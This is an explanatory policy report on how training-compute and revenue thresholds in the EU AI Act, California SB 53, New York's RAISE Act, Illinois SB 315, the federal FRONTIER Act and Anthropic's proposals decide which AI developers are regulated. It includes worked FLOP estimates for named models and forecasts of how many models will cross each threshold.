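# Coverage thresholds in AI companies' regulatory proposals and whom they would bind

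## How a coverage rule decides which AI developers are regulated

A coverage rule is the part of a law or proposed law that defines which developers or models it applies to. Laws on advanced AI need one because legislators mostly want to regulate the few companies that train the most capable models, not the many that build on them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws with such rules since September 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied duties to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a federal bill is before Congress. AI companies have tried to shape these rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported California's law, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports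 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has endorsed the framework the three states share. Both companies made their own proposals in 2026. A company that drafts a coverage rule can usually tell in advance whether the rule would cover that company, its rivals, or both.

Most of these rules use the same few tests. A compute cutoff covers models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. A revenue or spending test covers companies whose revenue or spending exceeds a stated amount. A capability trigger covers models that have shown in testing that they can do specified dangerous things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Exemptions then exclude some developers who would otherwise be covered. For example, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not apply to accredited colleges in the state to the extent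 that they are doing academic research on AI models.

Of the exemptions, companies argue most about the one for open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

### Estimating training compute

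A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractions. In coverage rules, the FLOP count is always the total for all of training. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, and the two are often confused. The two totals that matter most are 10^25, or ten million billion billion operations, and 10^26, ten times as many.

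The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers train a language model on tokens, which are fragments of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction (the forward pass). Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), a paper on how performance grows with model size, calls this the common approximation.

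Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, is an easy case. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own stated figure is also 3.8 × 10^25.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It is a mixture-of-experts model: the network contains many separate blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only active parameters do arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula:

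6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. As a rough check, DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, a believable rate for the Nvidia chips it used.

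Llama 3.1 405B is well above the 10^25 threshold and well below the 10^26 one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the higher threshold with a model of that size. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, at a third of the lower threshold and a thirtieth of the higher. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips finished pre-training in under two months, and at the same pace it would have needed about four and a half years to reach 10^26. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but these two are good for practice because their developers published the inputs to the calculation. Outsiders have to guess at those inputs when developers keep them private.

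The legal count also covers slightly more than the formula. SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA archive of AI laws, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because everything after pre-training took about 4% of the chip-hours, but it would matter for a developer that uses a lot of compute in the later stages. The statute also counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so each operation in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for much of its training counts the same as a more precise one.

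### Covering a model and covering a company

A coverage rule can apply to individual models or to the companies that develop them. The EU AI Act applies its threshold to models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties regardless of the provider's size or finances. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds this threshold, but DeepSeek-V3 does not.

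SB 53 starts with the model and then adds the company. Its definitions run in sequence. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. (The bill's figure was $100 million until the legislature raised it to meet opponents' concerns.)

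The duties depend on these last two definitions. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, intended uses, supported languages and contact information. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These requirements are little work for an organization that could afford the training run.

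Large frontier developers have all of these duties and more. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess catastrophic risks, when they bring in outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased weights and how they decide whether to deploy a model. Their transparency reports must summarize the risk assessments for each new model. They must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from using their own models internally. New York copied this structure and made penalties depend on the tier too. Its attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones under a clause that names only large frontier developers.

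Because the second step depends on facts about the company, the same model can create different duties for different developers. Suppose two labs each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One had $40 million in revenue last year, and the other belongs to a group that had $10 billion. California requires the short report from both, but a framework only from the second. If the first lab's revenue then rises to $600 million, the heavier duties apply from the following January, even if the model hasn't changed. They would apply sooner if a large company bought the lab, since affiliates' revenue counts.

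A company is not covered because of its size alone, though. A company with Meta's revenue whose largest model was Llama 3.1 405B would not be a frontier developer in California, let alone a large one. A large frontier developer's framework also has to cover only its frontier models, not its smaller ones. Firms that only use other companies' models are not covered either. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that under New York's version, a company that only deploys, licenses, hosts or builds applications on models that others developed is not a frontier developer.

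### "And" versus "or"

SB 53's heavier tier covers only developers that meet both a model test and a revenue test. If meeting either test were enough, the law would also cover a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a small model for forecasting demand, as well as a ten-person lab with almost no income that had obtained enough chips for a frontier training run. Adding a test with "and" can only shrink the group covered, because a developer escapes by failing any one test, while adding a test with "or" can only enlarge it.

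Joining two tests with "and" excludes developers that pass one and fail the other, and sometimes there are almost none. Under New York's law as the legislature first passed it in 2025, a model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million in compute costs to train (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for its V3 model. At that price and V3's training efficiency, a 10^26 run would cost about $160 million, and a less efficient developer would pay more. So nearly any model over the compute cutoff would also have passed the cost test, at least until training became about 40% cheaper.

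The same definition also covered certain models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, if the existing one was a frontier model. Distillation can take far less compute, so the definition could have covered models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The amended law instead adopted California's definition of a covered model and dropped the cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

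### The rules in law and before Congress

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also follows California's definitions, so the three state laws set the same two thresholds. They differ in what they require of developers that meet those thresholds (Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers) and in when they take effect. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, as KPMG notes, and New York's takes effect a year later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

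The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its compute cutoff is 10^26. The figure is garbled in the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), confirms it.

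| Rule | Status | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Any general-purpose model | Models presumed to pose systemic risk: above 10^25 FLOP | Article 51 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Same, with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | AGORA |
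| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company disclosures from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in California | Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026, and referred to committee | Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | *Large:* same, with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. *Very large:* revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | U.S. House of Representatives |

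The federal bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and could face emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers would also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which would judge whether their precautions are adequate and whether they follow them.

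The bill's money figures are totals for the previous 36 months, so they are not directly comparable with California's. Per year, $50 million is about $17 million, and $5 billion is about $1.7 billion, a little over three times California's figure. The bill also uses the term "large frontier developer" for a different set of companies. A young lab above the compute cutoff that earns $300 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California. An established software company that earns $2 billion a year, has trained one model above 10^26 and has spent $400 million on AI over the same period would be large in California but not under the federal bill.

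That second company has the most to gain from the bill. The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing similar duties, and Trahan's office says it is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If the clause worked as the sponsors intend, the software company would be subject to the lightest federal tier instead of California's framework duties.

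## Training-compute cutoffs in company proposals

All the laws and bills in the table above use a compute cutoff. AI company staff helped write an early case for one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models and tried to work out how a law could define them. Its 24 authors included Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. None listed Anthropic or Meta as an employer. The paper cautions that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's organization, so it is better evidence of what company staff thought than of their employers' positions.

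Their case for compute was mostly practical. A cutoff is simple and objective, and because compute is expensive, a developer that exceeds it can probably afford to comply. Developers also plan the compute for a large training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons, so they know beforehand whether they will exceed the cutoff. That matters if some duties apply before or during training, such as a risk assessment ahead of the run, because a test of the finished model would come too late for those duties.

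A compute cutoff is useful only if compute is related to danger. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that models trained with more compute have tended to have broader and deeper abilities, so they should be more likely to have dangerous ones too. But they wrote that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, and they made no definite recommendation on how to decide which models to regulate.

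Compute is also easier to observe than the other ingredients of a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while a large training run needs a building full of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes the usual argument that compute is detectable, excludable (governments can restrict access to the chips) and quantifiable. In practice, regulators have made little use of detectability. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

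### From 10^26 to 10^25

The 2023 paper gives 10^26 only as an example. It suggests that a law might treat models above that level as potentially dangerous and exempt all models below it, so that small and academic developers would know for certain that the rules did not apply to them. It estimates that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the threshold for its reporting requirements at 10^26 operations of training compute. The EU chose 10^25 for the AI Act. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, observe in *Beyond FLOPs* that the two jurisdictions picked different numbers without elaborating on why. The European Commission has since said that the capabilities of models above its threshold are not yet well enough understood, which explains why it has a threshold but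 gives little reason for setting it at 10^25.

California's SB 53 kept the American threshold of 10^26 training FLOP. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it called that threshold "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall outside it, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn recount. In June 2026 the company proposed a lower threshold in a framework that would cover developers of models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP, provided that they also pass a test of AI revenue or research spending (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has since used the same compute threshold in a draft bill, which the investor David Sacks attacked in October for that threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

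Anthropic gives no reason for choosing 10^25 over 10^26. The closest it comes is saying that its thresholds reflect "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". That implies that some potentially dangerous models need less than 10^26, but the scope section cites no model, test result or estimate to support it. It also says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. This is a reason to expect any fixed number to go out of date, but it isn't a reason to start with 10^25 rather than 10^26.

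Anthropic may have had two reasons for choosing a lower compute threshold, though its scope section gives neither. A single figure on both sides of the Atlantic would spare developers a second calculation. A lower threshold also causes less over-coverage when paired with a financial test, which excludes most of the small developers the threshold would otherwise cover. By contrast, Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who have studied how to measure the EU's threshold, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

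### What goes into the total

Compute is objective only once everyone agrees on what to add up. The previous section's formula works from parameters and training tokens. A developer can also work from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually achieved (the utilization). *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models, applies the EU's version of this method stage by stage. One small stage used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, at a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30%:

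16 × 10,674 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP

The larger model's total across all stages is about 4.6 × 10^23, far below either threshold. The developers got a total about 2.2 times higher using utilization rates measured for each stage than using a flat 30%. That difference doesn't affect whether this model is covered, but the same correction would raise an estimate of 6 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold.

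SB 53 counts a developer's later training of a model, along with the original run, toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. It doesn't mention trial runs or failed runs, so the natural reading leaves them out, even though developers learn from them. Counting later training means a model can cross the threshold long after its release. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then adds three rounds of training at 1.5 × 10^25 each. No single run reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If the rule counted only the largest run, the developer would stay below the threshold no matter how many such rounds it added. Anthropic's scope provisions refer to models "requiring" a certain amount of compute and don't specify which stages count, so a bill based on them would have to do so.

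In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This stage used very little of DeepSeek-V3's compute. For the larger *Thomson* model, further pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning together made up 85% of the total. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work a model does when it answers a user. SB 53 refers to computing power used for reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts, but a developer near the threshold would have reason to argue that it doesn't.

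*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a paper on how models gain from computing longer when used, points out that the extra training needed to teach a model to do this can take very little compute and still improve its performance a lot. Such training could therefore make a model much more capable while barely raising its training-compute total, even if the developer counted every operation.

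**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since it needs only the forward pass. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of those tokens, that took another 4 × 10^24. Counting the generation brings the developer's total to 1.3 × 10^25, which puts it above a 10^25 threshold. The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, include synthetic data generation in the total. SB 53's definition does not mention it.

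Distillation can create a much larger gap between the compute counted for a model and the compute behind its abilities. A small model trained on a large model's outputs gains some of the large model's ability, but the compute that produced that ability counts toward the large model's total. The clause on distilled models that New York dropped from the RAISE Act was meant to address this gap.

Anthropic's framework treats distillation as a threat, but addresses it only through covered developers, who would have to watch for unauthorized attempts to distill their models and would get official channels for reporting them. A company that succeeded in such an attempt would still fall outside the framework if its own training stayed under 10^25 and it had no larger model.

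**Computation at the time of use.** A model can spend more computation on a question by reasoning at greater length, or by trying many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory approach don't address this. Ansari draws on Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways of getting frontier abilities without crossing a training cutoff: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of computation at the time of use. As an example of the last, Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and a hundredfold saving seems unlikely to hold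 across all tasks.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including computation at the time of use in any measure of a model's potential. It is hard to see how a coverage rule could do that directly, because the amount depends on the user and the question, it has no natural end point, and the developer cannot observe it when the weights are public. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), staff of the Institute for Law & AI writing for themselves, also offer a counterargument in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. For any fixed amount of computation at the time of use, they argue, the model with more training compute tends to do better. If that is right, training compute still ranks models roughly correctly when they use similar amounts of computation at the time of use. However, a particular number, such as 10^26, no longer corresponds to a particular level of ability.

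### A frontier model below both lines

DeepSeek's R1 illustrates these gaps. DeepSeek made this reasoning model by further training V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Even if the further training had doubled that total, R1 would have taken 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold and a fifteenth of California's. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3. R1 reached that level with V3's mixture-of-experts design and with training that taught it to reason at length before answering. The EU's and California's compute totals do not account for the time R1 spends reasoning when it answers.

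The same list includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, reports 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's later Qwen3 models.

Mixture-of-experts designs have since become common, and they can reduce the training operations for a model of a given total size by more than a factor of ten. *UberWeb* reports that Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That makes 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, with almost the same total number of parameters, took 29 times as many. A developer can therefore build a very large network and stay well under 10^25 operations without trying to evade anything. The comparison doesn't show that Trinity Large is as capable as Llama, because parameter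 counts are a poor guide to how good a model is.

Developers could also evade a cutoff deliberately. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues worried that a developer could release the weights of a model trained just below the cutoff, and someone else could then train it further, taking the combined total over. They suggested minimal requirements for open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below any cutoff. With a cutoff of 10^26, those requirements would have started at 10^25 or 10^24. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn say developers might stop training just short of the cutoff, leaving their models worse and more error-prone than they needed to be.

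### Who stands above each line

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list runs to June 2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. For each developer, the table gives the listed model with the highest numerical estimate.

| Developer | Model | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence |
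|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High precision |
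| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High precision |

Only two models have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is little more than an informed guess. Epoch AI thinks training it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Eight other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI infers from their performance and their developers' hardware that they passed 10^25, so some of them could also be above 10^26.

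Only 9 of the 33 entries have the high-precision label. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the 10^25 cutoff. Several entries are so close to that cutoff that an error half that size would remove them. Epoch AI also names 22 more models that it thinks are below the cutoff but can't confidently rule out. In its wider database, *Data on AI Models*, even a "likely" figure is accurate only to within a factor of 10, which is also the ratio between the two cutoffs.

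The list is also old by the standards of the field. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25. If that pace had continued, the total would be near 70 by December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios for 2027 of about 10 and 80. The projection counts a base model and everything later trained from it as one, so a regulator counting each release would find more. It does not give the number of developers. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

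A 10^25 run costs tens of millions of dollars, by Epoch AI's estimate of September 2025, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions. The earlier calculation from DeepSeek's figures puts a 10^25 run somewhat lower, at about $16 million, and a 10^26 run at about $160 million. These figures cover the compute for the run, not salaries or earlier experiments. By either estimate, a 10^26 threshold limits coverage to organizations that can spend at least $100 million on one model, while a well-funded startup could cross a 10^25 threshold.

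On the June 2025 figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds ten developers: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Zhipu, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection. This surely overstates the effect today, because training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer at 6 × 10^25 in early 2025 would have passed 10^26 within a few months. OpenAI and Google are very probably above both thresholds by now. The choice more likely still matters for developers in the lower half of the table and for newer companies that have since reached 10^25. Three of the ten, Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei, are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models the California report counted as frontier, are not on the list.

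These additions are based on compute alone, and Anthropic's financial test would remove some of them. The lower cutoff would also cover more models from companies that are covered anyway. Four of the five Claude models on Epoch AI's list have compute estimates between 10^25 and 10^26. But many capable small models would still fall below the lower cutoff. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less compute than that.

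### Compute as a first filter

Academics, as well as companies such as Meta, object to relying on compute. The objection with the most influence on American state law is probably the one in the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. There, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". They accepted the main practical arguments for such thresholds: fairly authoritative ways to measure compute exist, developers can estimate it before training, and whoever runs the data center could in principle verify it.

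But they also list five weaknesses. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, so one number can't suit them all. For example, Epoch AI found no image generators above 10^25, even among the top-ranked ones. The numbers may need very frequent updates as training becomes more efficient. Compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model or how its developer releases it. Two newer trends make all of these problems worse. Computation is shifting from training to use, and distillation and synthetic data create accounting problems.

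Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, has since become more critical of compute thresholds. According to Ansari's description of her later work, she considers them shortsighted and the relationship between compute and risk unstable.

Weil and colleagues, commenting on a draft of the California report in April 2025, defend compute more warmly, calling it an "excellent initial filter". They point out that every threshold is a little arbitrary, and that governments set speed limits at 65 rather than 66 miles per hour without much trouble. Because models differ in compute by factors of ten, most developers can easily tell which side of a line they are on. Training compute is also fairly hard to game, with distillation as the main exception. Capability tests track danger more closely but are harder to define and carry out. Weil and colleagues therefore recommend using compute first and capability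 tests second, with exemptions and lighter tiers for developers that a legislature wants to spare.

The two sides are closer than their wording suggests. The final California report also says that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as a first screen that is easy to apply. Ansari reaches the same position by studying the computation used when models run. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, whose article attacks FLOP thresholds, accept that developers need clear criteria and that a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

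They are less clear about where a first filter should sit. If a second test follows, covering too many models at first does little harm, because the second test can release the harmless ones. But a model that the filter misses never reaches the second test. This favours a low threshold, and is a better argument for 10^25 than any that Anthropic offers, but it holds only if the second test measures danger. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both pair a compute test with a financial one. Because a developer must meet both, the financial test can exempt a developer but can't bring in a model like R1 that the compute test misses.

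The EU AI Act provides ways to correct a compute threshold that covers too many models or too few. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has comparable capabilities. The Commission may consider benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of registered business users, among other factors. A scientific panel can also alert it to models that the threshold misses. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's framework lets a regulator extend coverage to an individual model in this way.

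## How compute cutoffs age and who may change them

A fixed compute cutoff ages in two ways. Training runs grow, so more developers cross it every year. Training methods also improve, so a given ability takes less compute, and a model as dangerous as today's largest may eventually fall below the cutoff. Growth is a reason to raise the cutoff and efficiency is a reason to lower it, so it matters who may change it and in which direction.

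### The two rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Take a developer whose largest model took 10^24 FLOP. If its runs grow at the frontier's pace, it reaches 10^25 after

log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43 years

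or about 17 months (15 to 20 months across the interval), and 10^26 after another 17. Few startups can keep that up, because the cost of training at the frontier rises about 3.5-fold a year. A developer that spends the same amount on every run gains only from better chips, which deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. It would need almost six years to reach 10^25. How soon a startup crosses a fixed line therefore depends mainly on how much money it raises.

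Efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to decide when two models are equally capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell 2.7-fold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

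MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, about 60-fold a year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies how governments could restrain AI development.) For each level of ability, the paper measures how fast the lowest training compute used to reach it fell as new models set records. The overall figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

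The table shows what each rate would do to the ability that 10^26 FLOP buys today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same ability after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 95% interval) | 5.6 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| 2.7-fold (central estimate) | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2 years 4 months |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 year 8 months |
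| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The 60-fold figure is an outlier, but it comes close to measuring how soon followers can match an ability that the leaders already have, which a regulator needs to know. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from growing compute budgets rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, developers who stay below a cutoff would gain less than the headline rates suggest, and efficiency gains would take longer to make the cutoff outdated.

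With fivefold growth and the central 2.7-fold efficiency gain combined, the developer at 10^24 would match the capability that 10^26 achieves today after about 21 months, with a run of only 1.7 × 10^25. It would not reach 10^26 for another 13 months, so a 10^26 cutoff would leave it outside the law for more than a year with a model as capable as ones the law covers now. A 10^25 cutoff would cover the developer about four months before it reached that capability.

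The same arithmetic gives an argument for 10^25 that Anthropic could have made. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has halved every 8.4 months since President Biden's order of October 2023, then by June 2026, when Anthropic published its framework, about 7 × 10^24 operations could achieve what took the order's 10^26 in 2023. Anyone who thought 10^26 was the right threshold then should favour one near 10^25 now. The argument's weak point is its assumption that 10^26 was right in 2023. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, so nobody in 2023 could have shown that danger began there.

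*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that as training becomes more efficient, governments will have to lower a compute threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model, compute cutoffs would probably stop working altogether. The paper is concerned with a ban on large training runs, which a single missed model could defeat. A disclosure law like SB 53 can miss more models and still serve its purpose.

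### Forecasts and what has happened since

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each cutoff. They started from the total compute in use for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. (In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.) Since nobody knows how large the largest run will be, they varied its share of the total, mostly between 5% and 50%. A thousand simulations gave these medians and 90% intervals for the number of models released by the end of each year:

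| Cutoff | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025 instead starts from the largest training run and assumes that other models will be distributed below it as they have been historically. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 the median rises to 235, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The two forecasts aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

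Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% interval. This is a weak test, since they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The evidence since then is mixed. Extrapolating Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 from June 2025 at its 2024 pace gives 45 models by the end of that year, which equals the median forecast.

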